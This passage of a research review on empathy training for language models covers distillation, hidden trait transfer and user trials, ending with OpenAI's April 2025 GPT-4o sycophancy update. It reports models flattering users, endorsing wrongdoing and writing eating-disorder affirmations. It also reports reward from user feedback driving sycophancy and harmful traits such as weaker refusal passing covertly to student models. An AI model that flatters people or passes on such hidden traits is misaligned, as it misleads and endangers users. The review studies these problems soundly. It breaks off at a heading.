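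Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits each model tends to choose. They gave it two adjectives, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. GLM then judged from the reply which one the model had chosen. After the three students were trained on the loving constitution, their rankings of about 150 traits became more alike, and the average correlation between those rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The flourishing version of Llama leaned less towards sycophancy than the loving one. GLM was both teacher and judge, and the researchers acknowledge that such judgments could be circular.

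### General ability

Maiya and colleagues ran five standard tests on three of the characters. The table shows the percentage scores on the two most relevant, TruthfulQA and MMLU.

| Model and test | Original | Loving | Flourishing | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.4 | 47.9 | 35.6 |
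| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 35.8 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 56.8 |

Open Character Training concludes that only the misaligned character caused notable losses, which makes sense because its constitution encourages misleading advice. But Qwen trained on the loving constitution lost 7.3 points on TruthfulQA, more than four times the standard error of the difference. Warmth probably isn't the cause, since Qwen lost almost as much with the flourishing constitution, which includes an instruction to be honest. Llama barely changed with the loving constitution, and Gemma improved.

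These results don't contradict the Oxford experiment. The tests are multiple-choice, a format in which Ibrahim and colleagues also found little damage, and none involves a user who is sad or mistaken. The table also leaves out the sycophantic character, so it can't show how much deliberate flattery would reduce accuracy.

### Traits in unrelated data

The introspection stage draws on earlier evidence that a model's text can pass on traits no reader would notice in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment under many conditions in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

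The researchers use a system prompt to make the teacher love a certain animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers. A student that starts as the same model without the prompt trains on 10,000 of these lists, then answers questions about its favourite animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' versions, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers from a copy of itself prompted to love wolves.

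Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Its main condition is that teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher then acquires a trait through a small change in its weights, $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix of how strongly each weight affects the model's outputs on the number lists. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, and so

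$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. The calculation assumes the teacher's weights were changed, so it applies only loosely to a teacher with a system prompt.

A toy model illustrates the condition. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. Its output on numbers is $a + b$, and its liking for wolves is $b$. The teacher's $b$ rises to 0.1, so its output on numbers does too. A student that trains only to match that output will raise both weights equally, ending at $a = b = 0.05$, and so pick up half of the teacher's liking for wolves from numbers alone. A model from another family might use $a$ and a third weight, $c$, for numbers, and $b$ only for wolves. It could match the same output while $b$ stayed at 0.

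The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared with full fine-tuning, was weak at very low or very high LoRA ranks, and mostly vanished if the system prompt changed between training and testing. Llama 3.1 didn't show it at all. But for some animals the effect was strongest at ranks 8 and 64, the ranks that Xie and colleagues and Maiya and colleagues used for their students.

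Harmful traits can pass between copies of a model, just as animal preferences can. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Students trained only on the teacher's harmless answers took on up to 61% of the change.

### A teacher from another family

Most empathy data comes from a teacher that doesn't share the student's starting weights. GPT-4o taught Llama and Mistral, Claude taught the models in TIDE, and GLM taught all three of Maiya and colleagues' students. PRIDE's teacher and student are both Qwen models, but they differ in size, so they can't have started from the same weights. The kind of transfer that Cloud and colleagues studied is weak or absent between models with different starting weights. The main exception among the experiments described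 so far is the Oxford one, in which GPT-4o trained on replies it had rewritten.

This is only partly reassuring, because lists of numbers are a poor substitute for empathy data. The numbers contain no opinion about wolves, but a reply to a distressed person can explicitly tell them that they are right. A student trained on such replies can learn to agree by imitating them, whatever its starting weights.

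Less obvious transfer may also cross model families. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B with opposite attitudes to harm. In a test where the model runs an operation for a company, one version was more willing to put people at risk to get the job done, and the other was less willing. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and students from three other model families trained on only the correct answers.

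The percentages below show how often two of the students chose the option that avoided harm.

| Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5 | 28.1 | 23.5 |

The answers had nothing to do with safety, yet the two students ended up over 20 points apart depending on which teacher had written them. The effect was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model, and Granite hardly picked up the attitude from it. Tang and Yen had pushed the two teachers in opposite directions, so these gaps are probably larger than two ordinary teachers would produce.

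Part of the effect comes from the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of the training loss shrank the gap by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. In the simpler case where teacher and student come from the same model, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that just five tokens in each reply accounted for about 70% of the difference the trait made to the reply's probability. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students also pick up visible habits, tending to reproduce their own teacher's sentence patterns in both mathematics and conversation.

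Rewriting the answers did not solve the problem. When Tang and Yen had a different model paraphrase every answer, the two groups of students still differed. The choice of paraphrasing model also affected the students. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from the unaltered version of the teacher, its harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points if a Mistral model had paraphrased the answers and rose by 18.6 if Granite had.

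This matters for empathy data because GPT-4o rewrote so much of it, including human replies for Xie and colleagues and old ChatGPT replies for the Oxford team. A student can still pick up GPT-4o's tendencies from a reply that a human first wrote. Tang and Yen tested attitudes to harm but not agreement with users, so it's unclear which of those tendencies would transfer. Even within safety, only some traits transferred, and the students' willingness to answer harmful requests didn't consistently follow their teacher's.

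Subsequent preference training with DPO on general safety examples raised harm avoidance in every student. However, students of the harm-accepting teacher still scored lower than students of the unaltered teacher, by 13 points for Qwen and 7 points for Granite.

### Screening replies for sycophancy

A developer who suspects that a teacher is sycophantic could look for the trait in its replies before training on them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Persona Vectors*. They have a model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, for example to flatter the user and to be honest. The difference between the model's average hidden states for the two sets of replies gives a direction for sycophancy, $v$, like the steering directions in the previous section.

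To screen a dataset, they feed each training reply $y_i$ through the untrained student and measure how far its hidden state $h(y_i)$ lies along $v$. They do the same for $y'_i$, the student's own reply to the same message, and average the differences:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\left(h(y_i)-h(y'_i)\right)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Suppose hidden states have two numbers and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The teacher tells the man with high blood pressure that he knows his own body best, and the state for this reply is $(2, 1)$, which lies 2.0 along $v$. The student's own reply has the state $(1, 0)$, which lies 0.6 along $v$, so the difference is 1.4. Training on many replies like the teacher's should move the student towards sycophancy. A kind correction with the state $(1.5, -0.25)$ would lie only 0.1 further along $v$ than the student's reply. Subtracting the student's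 value matters because replies on some subjects may score high whoever writes them.

Chen and colleagues found that the measure predicted how a model's traits would shift after fine-tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used a related direction to compare real training sets for three open models. That direction came from 450 opinion questions, each with one answer that agreed with the user and one that didn't. For all three models, the four datasets that scored highest were SFT datasets. The researchers point out that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused the sycophancy.

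They also tested the models themselves. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies before SFT, after SFT and in the finished model.

| Model | Validation and other social sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 41.2, 76.6, 74.5 | 65.9, 53.4, 42.6 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 52.9, 83.9, 86.8 | 78.4, 60.5, 67.9 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 47.5, 74.5, 74.0 | 59.0, 50.9, 45.7 |

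SFT on ordinary instruction data made these models much more validating but less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. A single sycophancy score would hide these opposite effects. Before SFT, the models needed a different prompt and often wrote incoherent text, so the size of the changes is uncertain. The social measure is also flawed because, as described earlier, it counts emotional validation as sycophancy.

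The same problem could affect screening. If $v$ points partly towards warmth, removing the highest-scoring replies from an empathy dataset would remove kind ones along with dishonest ones. A better direction would come from pairs of equally warm replies in which one agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it.

### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues also proposed a way to keep the data and limit its effect. During fine-tuning, they add the sycophancy direction to the student's hidden states, then remove it when the student is in use:

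$$h_{\text{training}} = h + c\,v \qquad h_{\text{in use}} = h$$

Adding the unwanted trait during training reduces how much of it the student learns, because training changes the weights only as far as needed to reproduce the example replies. If $c\,v$ already pushes the student towards agreeing, training changes the weights less in that direction. The developer then removes $c\,v$, which ends the push. Chen and colleagues call this preventative steering.

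Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on three models. They fine-tuned each on sycophantic data, which raised its sycophancy score to at least 89%. With the strongest steering they tried ($c = 3$), the score was 27.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, 59.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 76.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. Ordinary empathy data should be much less sycophantic, and how well steering would work on it is unknown.

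Stronger steering had little effect on general knowledge, with MMLU scores varying by at most 2.1 points. But its effect on how the models responded to harmful requests depended on the test. For Llama, the success rate of one set of attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test fell by about 2 points. On that second test, the larger Qwen's compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise, though a 17-point rise would be a serious safety problem if more runs confirmed it.

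Adding $c\,v$ during training may also make the student less warm, which Tang and colleagues didn't measure. Ogasawara and colleagues found that the directions for warmth and sycophancy overlap in at least one older model. If they overlap in the student too, the vector supplies some of the warmth during training, and the student would learn less of it from the examples. The student would then be colder than intended once the developer removed the vector.

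### Does sycophancy pass from teacher to student?

No published study appears to measure directly whether students inherit a teacher's sycophancy. Among the nearest experiments, Maiya and colleagues trained sycophantic students on a teacher instructed to flatter, so the transfer was deliberate. The Oxford team varied the tone of the training replies but not the teacher's sycophancy. Tang and Yen varied the teacher and kept the questions the same, but measured a different trait.

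Tang and Yen's design would suit the question well. Researchers could train two equally warm versions of one teacher, one that goes along with false beliefs and one that kindly corrects them. Both would reply to the same distressed messages, and students from another model family would train on the replies. Researchers could then use the Oxford questions, with and without a stated false belief, to measure how much of the difference between the teachers had passed to the students.

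The researchers could separate open imitation from hidden transfer by running the comparison twice, once with all the replies and once with only those in which the teacher never agrees with a false claim. If the students still differed in the second run, checking each reply for false statements would not be enough, and developers would have to test the teacher itself before using its text.

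## Randomised trials: what warm and agreeable models do to users

Measuring how a chatbot affects its users requires more than scoring its replies. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the chatbot, so that later differences between the groups come from the versions or from chance. Three trials from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on how warm or agreeable models affect their users.

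None of the three trials used a distilled empathetic model. The chatbots were GPT-4o with special instructions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and ChatGPT. The results apply to a small student model only if its users respond in the same way, and a model that writes less well might well influence them less.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts.

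That figure covers only replies that take a clear position. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) define the endorsement rate as

$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{replies that affirm the action}}{\text{replies that affirm it} + \text{replies that reject it}}$$

The count excludes replies that answer the question without judging the user. For the 3,027 general requests for advice, this left the median model with 885 replies. People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The preprint reports a rate 47% higher for the models, and its chart labels this as a difference from the 39%, so the number is probably in percentage points. That would mean the models endorsed about 86% of the actions, more than twice the human rate.

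Another test used 2,000 Reddit posts whose top comment said the writer was in the wrong. The models could answer only with a verdict, and they cleared the writer 51% of the time, about what random guessing would produce. Because the set contained no posts in which the writer was in the right, the test can't distinguish a lenient model from one that judges badly.

The 11 models included Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are closely related to the student models in the distillation experiments. A developer should therefore measure how readily such a model sides with users before training it to be kind.

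The preprint gives detailed results for two experiments, both with participants from Prolific. In one, 804 people read one of four disputes taken from Reddit and imagined being the writer. They then read a reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions made the model treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower scores were with the agreeable version. The first two rows are in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

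| Outcome | Someone else's dispute | The user's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right the user felt | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |

Repair meant apologising, doing something to make things better, or changing one's behaviour. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about what had happened. Still, a one-point change on a seven-point scale is large for a single conversation.

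The comparison model wasn't neutral, though. Its instructions called the user's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the measured effect combines two things. With $R$ for how right people felt on average,

$$R_{\text{agree}} - R_{\text{condemn}} = (R_{\text{agree}} - R_{\text{neutral}}) + (R_{\text{neutral}} - R_{\text{condemn}})$$

In the live chat, the two groups differed by 1.04 points. If an ordinary balanced chatbot would have left people halfway between them, agreement accounts for about half a point and condemnation for the rest. The preference for the agreeable model was also measured against the condemning one, so it shows that people would sooner return to a model that flatters them than to one that accuses them. It doesn't establish that they prefer flattery to fair advice.

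The agreeable model's advice was also not necessarily wrong. Reddit users had judged the four written disputes, but nobody outside the conflict judged the ones that people brought to the live chat, so some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants reported what they intended to do, not what they later did. The "dependence" in the title is based on their trust in the model and their stated likelihood of using it for similar questions, which is very different from relying on a chatbot for company.

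The *Science* version adds another experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. According to The Decoder, neither a neutral tone nor telling people that an AI had written the reply changed the effect.

Tone did matter for something else. In the experiment with written disputes, half the participants read replies in a plain style and half read versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound like a close friend. Friendliness didn't change how right people felt. It did change how much they rewarded the model for agreeing. If $F$ is 1 for a friendly reply and 0 for a plain one, the coefficients in the preprint imply

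$$\text{effect of agreement on return} = 0.83 - 0.57F$$

$$\text{effect of agreement on moral trust} = 0.61 - 0.63F$$

Agreeing raised people's likelihood of returning by 0.83 points when the reply was plain, but by only 0.26 when it was friendly. The gain in moral trust also disappeared with a friendly reply. These interpretations assume that the conditions were coded in the usual way, which fits the average percentages in the table. The statistical evidence for the 0.57-point difference is modest, since its interval reaches almost to zero.

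If the result holds up, it is good news for anyone who wants a student model to be both warm and honest. A model that tells people they were wrong seems to lose much less goodwill when it does so kindly. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth tends to make models agree with users more, but users may not require a friendly model to agree with them.

### Relationship-seeking in five doses

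Cheng's experiments measured the effect of a single reply or conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues followed people for four weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They varied how strongly a model behaved as if it wanted a relationship. Such a model shows humour and personality, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own, discloses more about itself over time, and expresses interest in continuing the friendship. These behaviours go well beyond empathy, and a student model could comfort people without most of them.

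The model was Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers changed it by steering, the method of adding a vector to the hidden states while a model writes. They learned the vector from pairs of replies instead of averaging hidden states. For a relationship-seeking reply $y^+$ and a relationship-avoiding one $y^-$, the loss for a vector $v$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta d\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid h+dv)}{p(y^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid h+dv)}{p(y^- \mid h)}\right]\right)$$

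Here $h$ is the hidden state at the chosen layer and $d$ is randomly 1 or −1. This is the DPO loss with a vector in place of new weights. When $d$ is 1, the loss falls if adding $v$ makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely. When $d$ is −1, it falls if subtracting $v$ makes the other reply more likely, so the same vector works in both directions.

The researchers multiply the vector by a dose of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it. The model is most relationship-seeking at 1, is the ordinary Llama at 0, and is cold and formal at −1. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed warmer and more personal at higher doses without becoming less coherent.

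A system prompt would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it by asking the model to change its style. When simulated users did this, the model's relationship-seeking score moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale under prompting and by less than 0.25 under steering.

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, and 1,996 of them completed at least one session. Each participant talked to one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, with about 400 people assigned to each dose. The researchers also assigned people, independently of dose, to discuss either their own emotional lives or UK policy, and gave half of them a model with a memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

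The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones. Everything except health is in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 |
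| Seeing the model as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Liking and attachment both peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower for the most relationship-seeking version. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking behaviour. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a dose of 0.28, between the ordinary Llama and the version people liked most.

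#### Liking, wanting and well-being

Following people over weeks was meant to separate liking something from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but people can want something they don't much like, as when someone keeps reaching for a phone that no longer gives much pleasure.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of that change came from falling ratings for the warmer models (−0.17 points per session), and the rest from rising ratings for the colder ones (+0.19). Anyone who rates a reply after a single reading is in the same position as a first-session participant. That includes model judges and Welivita and Pu's raters, whose scores Xie and colleagues used to train their student models.

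Wanting, measured by sadness at the end of the week's conversations, rose in every group, by an average of 1.9 points a week and somewhat faster at higher doses. Based on a rough calculation from the reported coefficients, the gap between the warm and cold groups was about 5 points in the first week and 7 in the last. Wanting did diverge from liking, but only slightly.

The overall rise is hard to interpret because most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose a paid daily task as well as a chatbot, and 93% of them said they had enjoyed the study. The study's ending doesn't bias the comparison between doses, since participants were randomised and all were losing the same income, but it could explain some of the rise that all groups shared.

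Kirk and colleagues also stress that users felt less understood as the month went on, and that this decline was faster with the warmer models. But the warmer models kept most of their advantage. By the same kind of calculation, their users still felt about 9 points more understood in the last week.

The researchers didn't want to rely on questionnaires alone, so they also let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end. The 44% who did had reported much more sadness than those who didn't. But averaged over the doses, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a relationship-seeking model than to a cold one.

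Kirk and colleagues sorted individual participants by whether their liking and wanting of the model had gone up or down. The most worrying result is that 23% wanted the model more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency forming. They estimate one extra person in this group for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or about 25% against 21%. When they compare emotional conversations with relationship-seeking models to policy conversations with cold ones, they estimate one extra person in every 11.

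The 23% is close to what chance would produce. Each of the two trends can go up or down, so if both were pure noise, about a quarter of people would show each of the four combinations. A fifth of the people with the cold models also showed the pattern, and few of them can have been becoming attached to a formal assistant. The difference between the groups is better evidence, but it rests on one-sided tests, which make a significant result easier to reach.

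Mood improved slightly more after a conversation with a warm model (by 2.5 points), but this benefit shrank over the month and did not appear on the validated scales of depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being. The 95% interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a sizeable average benefit or harm is very unlikely.

The topic of conversation mattered more than the model's manner. People who spent the month discussing their emotional lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues then compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the model only once. By that comparison, the policy group had improved and the emotional group hadn't changed, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm. But people weren't randomly assigned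 to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

Steering the model towards relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, slightly beyond the range used in the trial. Participants with the warmer versions were probably also hearing more agreement, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and agreement in any of these results. A student model whose developers had kept its sycophancy low might not have the same effect on users.

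The steering method would suit a trial of small models. Kirk and colleagues also trained vectors for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but chose the 70-billion version because it best balanced strength and coherence. For a distilled student, researchers could run an even simpler trial by assigning people to the model from either before or after empathy training and following both groups for a month.

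### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the same length with a commercial product, ChatGPT. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to hold personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

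The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever condition they were in.

Only the finding that voice and topic had no effect comes from the randomised comparison. The researchers did not assign the amount of use beyond a daily minimum, so the finding about heavy users is a correlation. If lonely people chat for 20 minutes a day and other people chat for 5, heavy use will go with loneliness even if the chatbot affects neither group. Adjusting for initial loneliness removes part of this problem, but someone whose month goes badly for other reasons may both feel lonelier and open the app more often. Heavy use could also cause loneliness by taking up evenings that people would have spent with friends. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to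 randomly assign how long people chat each day.

The lack of an effect from the assigned conditions is also weaker evidence than it looks. With about 327 people in each of two conditions, the standard error of the difference between them, before adjusting for people's starting scores, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{327}+\frac{1}{327}} \approx 0.08 \text{ standard deviations}$$

An effect as small as the 0.06 that Kirk and colleagues found for emotional conversations would usually go undetected. The two trials are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that a month of this kind of use changes the average person's well-being very little.

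Both trials compare one way of using a chatbot with another. Neither randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, so the results can't show whether a lonely person would be better off with a warm chatbot than with none.

### What the model itself contributes

A person's attachment to a chatbot may stem from their circumstances, the model's behaviour, or both. One way to examine the model's part is to give different models the same user message and compare their replies. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built the *INTIMA* benchmark for this. From 53 Reddit posts by people describing companionship with an AI, they identified 31 usable behaviours, such as naming the chatbot, preferring it to people, or using it in place of therapy. Three language models then wrote messages showing each behaviour, 368 in all.

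In one of these messages, the user told the chatbot that it was the only one who truly understood them. Gemma-3 replied that the message "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". Claude Sonnet 4 thanked the user and encouraged them to nurture their human relationships as well.

A judge model, Qwen-3, rates each reply as low, medium or high on eight traits. Four reinforce companionship: excessive agreement, human-like claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. The other four maintain boundaries, for example by suggesting human help or refusing to play a human role.

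Kaffee and colleagues tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. All four reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries; Gemma-3 reinforced it most and Phi-4 least. The order changed with the kind of message. When users expressed intimacy, Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person, but when they disclosed grief, loneliness or other vulnerabilities, Claude and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries. Of the replies that reinforced companionship, those that placed the AI above other people were the rarest.

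These scores measure what a model writes, not how it affects users, and some of the definitions would also cover ordinary empathy. The benchmark counts follow-up questions as attempts to retain the user when they go beyond what the user needs to know. A judge could well mark down "What do you think it is?", the listener's reply about the noises at night in EmpatheticDialogues, for this reason. Excessive agreement includes validating emotions without enough nuance, which leaves a great deal to the judge's discretion. A student model trained on empathetic replies would probably score as companionship-reinforcing even if it never encouraged anyone to depend on it.

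The judge is another source of doubt. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies the same measures with a panel of three judge models and takes the majority label. All three gave different labels in only about 1.6% of cases, compared with 22% if they had chosen at random. But the low figure doesn't show how often two judges outvoted the third, and it would be low anyway if most labels were the same.

The INTIMA results label one model only as "Gemma-3", without giving its size. That family includes the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions that PRIDE used as students. None of the four models tested was a student trained for empathy, and there appears to be no published INTIMA score for one. A developer could get a score at little expense by running the 368 messages through a student before and after distillation and comparing each trait separately. Validation would be expected to rise, but a rise in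 human-like claims, or in replies that set the AI above the user's friends, would be a reason to re-examine the training data.

### Comfort, attachment and addiction

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues (2025) question whether chatbot addiction is a sound concept, because there is too little evidence that users suffer negative consequences or function worse in daily life. The trials provide considerable support for that position and leave similar doubt about attachment.

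In psychology, someone who is attached to a particular person turns to them when frightened, gains confidence from their presence to do other things, and is distressed by separation. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress with a single question about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over, which people can also feel when a television series ends. Addiction normally implies that someone carries on despite harm to their health, work or relationships, and the month-long steering trial found no average harm from the warmer models. Kirk and colleagues think it is more apt to say that chatbots displace better activities than to compare their use to drug addiction.

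Many people also use these systems in moderation and value them. In the Reddit posts that Kaffee and colleagues analysed, users wrote things like "It feels like you get me". In a survey of companion-app users described in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive addictive abusive how AI companions affect our mental health*, 42% logged on a few times a week, 15% logged on every day, and more than 90% reported sessions of under an hour. Among the UK participants in the steering trial, a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily.

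Still, averages over a month can't exclude serious harm to a few people. About 800 participants in that trial talked to a relationship-seeking version, and nobody in the study used the button for reporting harm except for technical faults. When an event doesn't occur among $n$ people, a standard upper limit on its rate is

$$\frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{800} \approx 0.4\%$$

So even if we assume that nobody came to serious harm because nobody pressed the button, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one in 270. Companion services have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom will be in a worse state than volunteers in a monitored study. The trial also lasted four weeks, while some people have talked to the same chatbot for years and been distressed when a company changed or withdrew it.

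Whether a user's bond with a chatbot counts as attachment may matter less than whether it is warranted. People grow attached to houses, dogs and dead authors, and few would call this a mistake. An attachment to a chatbot might be unwarranted in two ways, which call for different remedies.

A user's reason for returning to a chatbot might rest on a false belief. Patience and constant availability are qualities a chatbot has, but someone who returns because it said it had missed them is responding to something that didn't happen. Relationship-seeking models made such false beliefs more likely. After a month with one, participants rated AI as seeming 11 points more conscious on a 100-point scale, and their belief that AI really is conscious rose by about 5 points, though most still didn't believe it. Whether any AI could be conscious is an open question, but a model's friendly manner isn't evidence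 either way, so a belief that shifts with that manner is poorly founded.

An attachment might also be unwarranted because it takes away more than it gives, even if the user has no illusions about the chatbot. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening instead of going to his bridge club may be losing something he would value more. If he talks to it at three in the morning and still goes to the club, it is hard to see what is wrong. The chatbot's replies could be identical in both cases, so rating the replies would not distinguish the two cases.

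Developers of student models can address the false beliefs more easily than the harm to the rest of a user's life. Claims of lived experience and human feeling, such as Mixtral's "I've been there too" about the dropped tacos, are visible in the text, so a developer can remove them from the training data and keep the sympathy. The harm to the rest of a user's life depends on how they use the chatbot, so editing the training data can't remove it in the same way.

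## GPT-4o: a warm model in public use

GPT-4o generated or rewrote training data for many of the student models described so far, but most people used it in ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it there in May 2024, made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year, and withdrew it in February 2026. The name therefore covers several versions that behaved differently, and the one notorious for flattery was in use for only a few days.

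### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In a test that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

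The model may have been moving in this direction for some time, since Zhang and colleagues' simulated users had already scored the March 2025 version far above the August 2024 version.

OpenAI trains these updates with SFT and then reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If $m$ is a reply's score from the existing signals, $u$ is its score from user feedback and $w$ is the weight on that feedback, the total reward is something like

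$$R = (1-w)\,m + w\,u$$

OpenAI hasn't published its formula, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a reply that kindly corrects the man who stopped his blood pressure tablets has $m = 0.8$ and $u = 0.5$, while one that tells him he knows his own body best has $m = 0.5$ and $u = 0.9$. With $w = 0.2$, the correction scores 0.74 and the flattery 0.58. With $w = 0.5$, the flattery scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, because the existing signals still rate the correction higher but carry less weight.

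OpenAI believes something similar happened when several changes that had each looked beneficial together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records a user's first impression of a reply, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial much of a warmer model's initial appeal wore off within a month.

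OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the update. The model did well on automatic tests, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their reactions more weight than the testers' concerns.

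That A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, and training had just begun to reward thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with users would do well in both training and the test. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch checks and committed to holding back a model over its behaviour even when user ratings are good.

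### Withdrawal, protest and lawsuits

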